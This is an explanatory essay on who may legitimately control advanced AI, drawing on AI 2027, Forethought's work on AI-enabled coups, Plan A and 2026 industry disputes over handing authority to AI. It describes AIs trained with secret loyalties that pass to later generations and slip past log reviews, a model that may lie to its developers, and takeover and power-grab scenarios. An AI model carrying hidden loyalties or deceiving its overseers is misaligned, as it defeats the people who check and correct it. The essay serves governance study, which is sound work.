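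Anthropic tries to limit the damage Claude's choices can do through a constitution under which Claude can decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to prevent its developers from retraining it or shutting it down. A mistaken refusal then does little harm if people can do the job themselves or use another model, but much more if they depend on the AI, as they would in Plan A, where an AI controls the missiles.

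Claude should refuse to help Anthropic seize power, but the same limit means it shouldn't stop the company from training a new version that would help. The constitution is therefore a better check on one rogue executive, who would need colleagues' help to retrain the model, than on leaders who act together. OpenBrain's committee similarly told its AI not to help with unapproved changes to the goals of future AIs, but the committee could approve such changes itself.

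A refusal also achieves little if another model will do the work, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. A law could require every frontier model to refuse to help with a power grab, but legislators would have to define "power grab" carefully, because judges can disagree about what a term means, as three federal judges did over "manipulate" in September.

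## Whether a small committee in control of AI is itself a danger

An AI that reliably follows orders would prevent the extinction in *AI 2027*'s race ending, but it would also give enormous power to whoever gives the orders. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's alignment work succeeds and its AIs obey the Oversight Committee, while elections and ordinary politics carry on. *AI 2027* concedes in an appendix that this can't last. People would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. Its members would then have to surrender it or use the AIs to end democracy, after which they could probably stay in power indefinitely.

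AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible. It predicts that the real struggle would happen in 2028, because Safer-4 could already predict that the choice would arise. By 2030 the committee's members would probably know how secure their power was, even if nobody outside the committee did.

### How the committee might give up power

In the hopeful version, some committee members plot against democracy, and others object and tell the press or Congress. Congress then demands that a more democratic body, perhaps Congress itself, control the AIs. Congress could do little against a united committee, because by then the AIs work throughout the government, industry and the military. But if the committee is split, the authors argue, neither side has sole control of the AIs and Congress regains real influence. Members who would have kept quiet about a plot may also be unwilling to defend it in public.

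Congress is much larger, so it is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. If some of its members tried to keep the power for themselves, others might be able to delay them until the next election.

All this depends on what the AIs do when the committee disagrees. Under OpenBrain's rules, a formal order from the committee outranks an order from a project leader, but AI 2027 doesn't specify how many votes make an order formal. If 11 of 20 members are enough, an 11 to 9 split puts the AIs on the majority's side. If an order must be unanimous, a divided committee can't give one, and nothing overrides the project leaders. The Spec would need another rule for this case. Elsewhere, the authors suggest one, which is to train military AIs to stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers.

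The committee could keep its power. Some members might have no moral objection. Others might have broken the law on their way up and fear what a superintelligent investigator would find. The AI could also offer them a nonviolent plan with very little risk of failure, like the coup it could organise in China.

Committee members could seize power for reasons that seem good to them. In November 2027, an executive might think he has to act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal to the White House. The President might think he should take control now, because nobody voted for the executive, and work out a long-term arrangement later. Each has good reason to fear the other, and any step either takes to protect himself gives the other more reason to fear him.

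People at real laboratories have worried about this for years. Court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit include an old email from Ilya Sutskever to Musk and Sam Altman about the danger of an "AGI dictatorship". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly every cognitive task.) Sutskever thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which someone could become a dictator if he chose to.

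### What has stopped people before

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power, each of which would remove something that has restrained rulers in the past.

A leader could use loyal AIs to replace people who might refuse an order, as the KGB unit did in 1991. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that the need for willing people also limits what an invading army or a company like Amazon can do. AI workers would remove that limit unless they refused too. Dictators normally have to keep their generals and secret police content, but a leader with loyal AIs could replace even the allies who helped him into power.

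He could also give the AIs a secret loyalty, which is hidden training that makes them serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. In *AI 2027*, a few executives and members of the security team could do this and have the AIs pass the loyalty on to each new generation. Government departments and armies would install these AIs themselves, believing them to be neutral. Plotters in the past had to recruit officers, any of whom might talk. Plotters with secretly loyal AIs would need very few recruits, so everyone else would be much less likely to get a warning.

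The remaining method is to keep the best AI away from rivals. Presidents, opposition parties, judges and newspapers have always had clever advisers. A faction with sole access to Safer-3 would be very hard to compete with, because Safer-3 could run a mass influence campaign better than the CIA. The faction could also let its rivals use a version that gave subtly bad advice.

If the Spec tells the AIs to obey the chief executive, he can use that formal authority to order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. *AI 2027* says this would probably not be illegal, so it could happen even if the company had trained the AIs to obey the law.

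Nobody on the committee tries any of this in November 2027. Some members have consciences, and others worry that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AIs would betray them. They would also have to deceive the alignment researchers who are trying to save their lives. Safer-1, OpenBrain's model at that point, reasons in plain English, so a hidden loyalty would be hard to disguise. This last obstacle has weakened by February, when OpenBrain relies on Safer-3, whose reasoning people can no longer fully follow. The power struggle that AI 2027 forecasts comes later that year.

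### Losing power without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. She doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote. In the future she describes, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete to promise voters the most money. Voters don't mind, because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else believes.

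Voters in this story lose their leverage mainly because nobody needs their work, so a strike would achieve nothing. Hadshar says she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level, so her argument depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work.

Control of AI by a small committee would be a big change from the present. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. After the merger in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has half of the world's computing power for AI, which is a bit like employing half of the workforce in an economy where AIs do nearly all the work.

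Rule by a small committee in control of AI might also be harder to recover from than past tyrannies. Nazi Germany lost a war and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that were run differently, but a single world power would have no such rivals. Even if several powers survived, Hadshar worries that they could use AI to enforce a permanent division of resources among themselves. Something close to this happens in the slowdown ending, where the American and Chinese AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce their treaty regardless of later orders. The treaty prevents a war but also reduces outside pressure on whoever controls each side.

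### A committee of twenty

Suppose the enlarged Oversight Committee has the maximum of ten executives and ten officials, including the President, and votes on every change to the Spec. If a change needs q votes out of 20, plotters need q votes to rewrite the Spec in their own favour, but they can block a correction with 20 − q + 1 members, which leaves the other side one vote short.

| Rule | Members needed to change the Spec | Members needed to block a correction | Executives that ten united officials would need for a change |
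|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Two thirds | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Unanimity | 20 | 1 | 10 |

The first two numbers in each row add up to 21, so for each extra vote a plot needs, one fewer member is enough to protect a bad Spec.

Suppose each member of a 20-person committee independently has a one in five chance of being willing to abuse the committee's power. Under simple majority, the chance that at least 11 are willing is about one in 1,800. Under a two-thirds rule, the chance that at least 14 are willing falls to about one in 540,000, but there is a 9% chance that at least seven are, which is enough to block a correction. Under unanimity, a plot has practically no chance, but there is a 99% chance that at least one member would block a correction.

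Committee members are not independent, so two thirds may be a worse compromise than it looks from these figures. The President can presumably dismiss most of the officials. If all ten officials vote as he wishes, he needs to win over only one executive under simple majority, or four under two thirds. Those ten votes can also block any correction under all three rules. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them, may matter more than the number of votes required.

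The committee could make power over the AIs easier to take away than to acquire by setting different voting thresholds. It might require 18 votes to give anyone more power, but only seven to suspend a recent change until a court had reviewed it. Somebody would have to decide which threshold applied to each proposal, and seven members could misuse the power to suspend, for example by holding up an urgent security fix. Still, a mistaken suspension is usually much easier to reverse than a successful plot.

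A voting rule can't prevent changes that are made without a vote. For example, three people who secretly alter the training data don't need 11 votes, or even a seat on the committee. The committee would have to find the alteration, so its other safeguards matter at least as much as the voting rule.

### Who can read the logs

OpenBrain's main safeguard is that every committee member can read the logs. This protects the members from one another much better than it protects the public from all of them. The safeguard also depends on AI. By February 2028, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 are thinking at 75 times human speed, as much thinking as 30 million people could do, so members would need AI assistants to search the records. If those assistants shared a secret loyalty, they could leave out whatever mattered.

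*AI 2040: Plan A* would open the logs of AI training to everyone, while keeping customers' conversations private. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that leaders would find it much harder to abuse their power if outsiders could see what goals and values went into the AIs. Anyone who gave the AIs a hidden loyalty would then have to conceal it from researchers around the world as well as from 19 colleagues. But publishing the logs would also reveal the training methods, which the committee in *AI 2027* would never do while racing China.

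An independent board could be a further check. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes one for a project run by the American government, without taking a position on whether such a project is a good idea. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject important steps, such as training a new model. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause. Workers with safety concerns would have a representative who kept them anonymous, and the project would have a plan for responding to an internal power grab.

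The proposal is weakest when the plotters are in charge. Staff would report dangerous capabilities to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch and two teams inside the project, so a president behind the plot might be among the first to learn of a report. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, who would be essential in that case.

Legal authority may not be enough for a board, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 when nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A board overseeing AI workers could be in a stronger position. If the Spec told the AIs to stop whenever the board ordered it, and they reliably obeyed, the board wouldn't need to win over 700 employees. But it would also be another small group with a great deal of power, so it would be safer if the board could only halt the AIs' work and had no authority to initiate it.

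Hadshar warns that safeguards often move power instead of spreading it. Auditing AIs for secret loyalties makes it harder for a company to stage a coup. But it would also remove any hidden way a well-meaning company might have kept to disable its AIs if the government used them to seize power. Similarly, government oversight of AI laboratories restrains executives but makes it easier for officials to abuse their position.

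Hadshar favours, among other measures, giving several branches of government access to the best AI. Congress could then search the committee's logs with its own AI assistants, and judges could understand a technical case much faster. This would partly answer the Vice President's objection in AI 2027 that Congress is too slow. It would work only if the President and the committee couldn't tamper with the AIs that Congress and the courts used, so each branch would need its own auditors and probably its own computers. Wider access would give more people a chance to misuse or steal a dangerous model, but Congress could get most of the benefit from a version that analyses documents and refuses to help with weapons.

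### One developer or several

Another way to limit the committee's power is to make sure it doesn't control the only advanced AI. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson compare a single project with several. They find it very unclear which would be better, and tentatively guess that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power.

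There are also good arguments for a single project. Hadshar and Davidson point out that it would give thieves fewer places to attack and might reduce racing between Western developers. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If America moved faster and built a larger lead, it might feel less pressure to hurry, but China might speed up in response.

Having more developers also creates more chances for one of them to make a terrible mistake. If each has an independent 10% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI, the risk that at least one will is 10% with one developer and about 41% with five. Having several developers gives better protection against a power grab by an executive than against such mistakes, because four companies with comparable AIs might be able to resist the fifth.

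Some capabilities are too dangerous to spread widely. When OpenBrain's researchers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers plans for a "mirror life" organism, built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, that would probably destroy the biosphere. Giving twenty companies unrestricted copies of such an AI would protect well against a dictator but very poorly against a single reckless employee. AI 2027 suggests sharing some capabilities with broad groups, but allowing the most powerful ones only while many people, helped by their own AIs, watch how they are used.

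Plan A relies more on spreading AI widely. Kokotajlo compares its rules on openness to ingredient labels on food. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, likes this part of the plan and contrasts it with an approach to safety that restricts the best models to laboratories, governments and chosen partners.

### Davidson's objection to Plan A

Davidson worries that all this would make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster, and the wood is the chips that Plan A lets countries keep adding while it holds back better software. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

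The plan estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. The full ten-thousandfold increase would make it 625 times faster, shortening it to 14 hours in 2040. Many more companies and countries would also have enough computing power to start an intelligence explosion. Each would know that a rival could secretly get far ahead within a week, which would be a reason to cheat first.

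Plan A's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. Suppose America cheats. If China destroys the American datacentres, it loses its own as well, and America may already have copied its new AI elsewhere. If China joins the race instead, both countries keep their datacentres. To stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

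If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, the danger of concentrated power could return in a worse form. Under Plan A, China nearly catches up with America in computing power and has access to the same published research, so it would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has now. Forethought's analysis treats a Chinese victory as likely to produce a single global dictator.

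Davidson nevertheless supports the basic idea of a slowdown and thinks that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists his criticism among the constructive ones. Davidson would start by limiting new chips and letting software improve slowly. Countries could add chips later if doing so proved safer, whereas hardly anyone would agree to destroy chips they already had. The drawback is that software leaks more easily than hardware, so secret projects could benefit from the improvements.

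If countries keep adding chips, Davidson suggests that highly reliable AIs should eventually decide when to bomb a cheating country's datacentres, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, because a president might hesitate for days. But no president, committee or legislature could then stop the attack if the AIs had made a mistake.

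## What right a few people have to decide for everyone

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* comes close to describing an Oversight Committee that is wise and never abuses its power. Its summary says the committee uses its power "in a way that is largely good for the world". A woman whose cancer the AI cures has little reason to complain about the result, but she can still object that a few strangers gambled with her life, that she could neither stop nor replace them, and that it went well partly by luck.

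Her objection is about legitimacy, meaning the right to decide for others as distinct from the power to do so. Philosophers have traced that right to authorisation by the people governed, fair procedure and good results.

### Authorisation, procedure and results

John Locke argued in 1689 that people are naturally free, so a government gets its authority only from their consent. Hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to be governed, so Locke also counted tacit consent, which people give by living in a country or even travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who can't afford to emigrate doesn't consent by staying. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who doesn't accept the captain's authority just because he won't jump into the sea. Nobody can move out of reach of a superintelligence, so the committee can't claim tacit consent either.

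Its best claim to authorisation comes through the President, whom Americans elected. But they elected him about three years before Agent-4 existed, nobody elected the executives, and most of the world's people aren't American.

A fair procedure can give people who lose a vote a reason to accept the result, even if they think it is wrong. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which a democratic process gives its participants "a kind of equality" at an essential stage. The six-to-four vote meets this standard among the ten members, assuming each has one vote. The four who lose therefore have some reason to accept the result, but everyone outside the group took no part in the vote.

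The remaining possible justification is good results. Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that an authority is legitimate if following it helps you do what you already have reason to do better than relying on your own judgment would. A patient following a pharmacist's dosage instructions is a simple example. The committee could make a similar argument, since its members have seen evidence on Agent-4 that the public hasn't.

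David Estlund replies that being right doesn't make someone the boss. Your neighbour may know better than you how to spend your money, but she has no right to spend it for you. Philip Pettit adds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. People in the slowdown ending are much better off than slaves, but they similarly depend on the committee's goodwill.

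A small group doesn't necessarily decide better than a large one. Suppose nine experts each have a 70% chance of being right about whether to continue. If they judge independently and decide by majority, they are right about 90% of the time. Ninety-nine citizens deciding the same way, each with a 60% chance, are right about 98% of the time. But if a misleading briefing lowers each citizen's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. More people help only if they have decent information and don't all make the same mistake.

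### Everyone the decision affects

Many democratic theorists hold that the people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Medieval lawyers developed a precursor to this principle, the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all, from a Roman rule about guardians who shared responsibility for a child. Edward I of England cited the maxim when he summoned the clergy to parliament in 1295.

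Robert Nozick thought the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it was too broad. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. So being affected isn't always enough. But the woman is deciding about her own life, and none of the men has a right to marry her, whereas OpenBrain is deciding whether to risk killing other people, who have a right not to be killed.

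Robert Goodin pointed out another problem in 2007. Who is affected depends on what gets decided, which depends on who takes part. He concluded that everyone who might be affected should count, which could include nearly everyone for almost any decision. That seems absurd for a village bypass, but a decision about Agent-4 could affect nearly everyone.

People who haven't been born are harder to include. They can't vote, and as Derek Parfit observed, a large enough decision changes which people will ever exist. Around 130 million babies are born each year, and at that rate the next 65 years of births would outnumber everyone alive today. A trustee who cast one vote for each of them would outvote the living, and one person would again be deciding for everyone. Wales instead has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review and advise public bodies but can't overrule them.

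A better way to respect future people may be to leave them able to make their own decisions. A committee that pauses in October can restart in November, but it can't undo extinction. Pausing also has victims, since about 60 million people die each year and the AI's cures might have saved some of them. Still, a small group has a much stronger claim to pause on everyone's behalf than to continue.

### The defence from emergency

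The committee could answer that it had no time to ask anyone, that publicity would help China, and that most people can't evaluate the evidence.

Expertise is the weakest of these reasons. A researcher can estimate the chance that Agent-4 is lying, but she has no more authority than a layperson to decide how large a risk of extinction is worth taking to stay ahead of China, because her training doesn't cover that question.

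The need for secrecy is a somewhat stronger reason to let a few people decide. Dennis Thompson has argued that a democracy may keep secrets if the public can openly debate what kinds of things should stay secret. Before the leak, the public didn't know that Agent-4 existed or who would decide what to do about it. OpenBrain could have disclosed both while protecting the model's weights and training methods.

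The best reason to let a few people decide for everyone is that they can act quickly, and constitutions have long allowed this in emergencies. In the Roman Republic, a consul, normally on the Senate's advice, named a dictator who had to step down within six months. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly, and later ones need 60%. Courts can rule on whether the emergency was valid.

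Such systems usually rely on some combination of three conditions: someone other than those who use the powers declares the emergency, the powers expire, and an outside body reviews their use. The table applies these conditions to the committee in *AI 2027*.

| Condition | Committee in October 2027 | Enlarged committee from November |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else declares the emergency | Hardly: the White House and OpenBrain create it by contract, and both sides get seats | No: the President and company leaders negotiate the arrangement and then sit on the committee |
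| The powers expire | No end date mentioned | No end date mentioned, and still in charge a year later |
| An outside body reviews their use | Congress issues subpoenas, with no result described | None described: only members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs |

According to the summary, America "brings in external oversight" in the slowdown ending. This refers to researchers who join the project to help with alignment and who act as a check on the AI but not on the committee.

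Congress could have set an end date for the committee's authority by law. A fixed number of days would be a poor limit because Agent-4 thinks so fast that it could do about three and a half years' worth of thinking in South Africa's 21 days. It would be safer for the authority to lapse whenever OpenBrain finished a new model, even if that happened sooner.

Review afterwards is also possible only if somebody is left to do it. Somebody will be if the committee shuts Agent-4 down by mistake, but not if it mistakenly keeps Agent-4 running. Emergency powers therefore suit a decision to stop much better than a decision to continue.

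They fit the committee's later decisions worst of all. In 1921 Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished a dictator who suspends the constitution to save it from one who uses his power to make a new one. A committee that stops a dangerous AI resembles the first, but when it decides whose orders a superintelligence will follow, it is closer to making a new constitution.

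OpenBrain's executives also helped to cause the emergency, by building Agent-4 and relying on it before they understood it. They may still be the best people to deal with the emergency, but helping to cause it doesn't give them a right to decide for everyone else.

### Asking the public

Ovadya and colleagues want democratic processes to take over some of these decisions. They mostly mean something like a citizens' assembly, in which a representative group, usually chosen by lot, hears from experts, deliberates and answers a question it has been given. Their "Democracy Levels" framework measures how much power an organisation has given such a process. The table uses their example, a set of rules on how AI may persuade people.

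| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The public recommends, and the company interprets |
| L2 | Writes the decision | The public's rules apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company can't veto the rules if they are feasible |
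| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions | A set event, such as the deployment of a new model, triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Governs the whole system | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could bind itself to a badly made decision if the participants were poorly informed or unrepresentative, or if somebody could manipulate the process.

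Most of the leading laboratories have tried gathering public input on how AI should behave. OpenAI funded experiments in "democratic inputs", Meta held community forums, and Google DeepMind ran a project called STELA. In 2023, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI to follow. It removed duplicates, edited the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles to train a model that it deployed.

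One clause is better than nothing, but Anthropic decided what to ask and what to do with the answers, so the exercise belongs at about L1. The journalist Garrison Lovely goes further in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), calling such exercises little more than "market research" because companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist.

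The framework allows an assembly to consider that question, but a company has little reason to ask it. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing power can harm companies less than regulation, a forced break-up or the loss of public trust. This is plausible for rules on persuasion but much less so for a vote that could end the company's main project, so a government would probably have to call that vote.

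Governments have sometimes given assemblies a real role. In 2017 an Irish advisory assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed by about two to one in a binding referendum the following year. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate assembly, which was also advisory, "without filter", but he then rejected or weakened many of them.

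Ireland's assembly spent five weekends over several months on abortion, so no assembly could have dealt with Agent-4 in October 2027. But OpenBrain had a warning from its tests of Agent-2 in January. An assembly could have started then on a general question, such as how much evidence of deception should be enough to take a model out of use. If its answer had been binding, the committee would have had to follow it in October rather than decide for itself.

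### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep making the most important decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

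Her article also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. He has also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

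The argument for handing decisions to AI is that once it is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. This is the argument from good results with an AI in place of the committee, so Estlund's reply applies equally well.

Executives at other companies objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

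Amodei answered on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

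The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief did not address his previous remarks on the topic, but Castro reports that he pointed to earlier essays and interviews where he had argued for democratic oversight. Axios stood by its story.

Amodei's distinction is useful. A passenger can refuse to get into a driverless car, and a legislature can ban the cars if they prove dangerous, so people keep authority over the task they have delegated. Nobody can opt out of an AI that decides how to distribute a country's wealth. That looks like governing, even if the AI does it very well. The 2024 essay therefore fits poorly with the distinction unless people could change the AI's decisions.

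An AI can also end up governing because people delegate one task after another to it. By mid-2028 in the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities no longer understand enough to know when to refuse, and they almost always accept its recommendations.

Altman and Wang's position has a gap too. OpenBrain's committee keeps humans in control throughout the slowdown ending, so it passes any test based only on whether people or machines are in charge, regardless of which people have control.

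Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over as the driving force in society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share this view because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The laboratories are making choices that bring a handover closer or push it further away, so there is good reason to ask who has the right to choose it. There would be little point in asking if it were inevitable.

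Lovely thinks the executives are arguing about the wrong decision. He thinks a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build AI that can replace human labour, which nobody has voted for. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, because a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. That is a serious reason not to give Washington sole control. But he also said joint governance would take years, and he has written that very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

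On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The two executives said that society must decide how far AI should go, but they didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

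OpenAI said something similar in 2023. Its *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but the company admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. More than three years later, the new proposal still leaves the mechanism to others.

### People outside the United States and China

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States and 17% in China, so a world assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lot would have around 40 Americans, 170 Chinese and 790 people from everywhere else. In 2021 a smaller assembly of this kind, the 100-person Global Assembly, presented a declaration at the COP26 climate summit, but no government had to follow it.

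Some countries could also bargain for a say. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government could threaten to withhold those machines. Withholding them would slow the building of new datacentres without affecting those already running. Bargaining this way would also distribute influence unfairly. Kenya has about three times as many people as the Netherlands, and they have just as much to lose from a misaligned AI, but Kenya has no such machines to withhold.

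Britain is trying to give more countries a say through diplomacy. The British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
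- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI. The G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose people can't vote their rulers out, so the compact would need the agreement of governments that don't fit his description. Leaving them out would be worse in practice, since a compact without China would do nothing to stop a race with China. Amodei's joint governance by elected governments would have the same problem, and would give no voice to the 1.4 billion people in China.

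The G20 can't make binding law, and the announcement mentions no penalty for a laboratory or government that ignores the guardrails. Smaller countries without a seat would have to hope that others speak for them. They might still benefit, because Burnham is offering other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which most couldn't build themselves.

If OpenBrain had followed the guardrail on openness, foreign governments might have heard about Agent-4 from the company in September 2027 instead of from a newspaper in October. They would have had about a month longer to object, but they still would not have had a vote.
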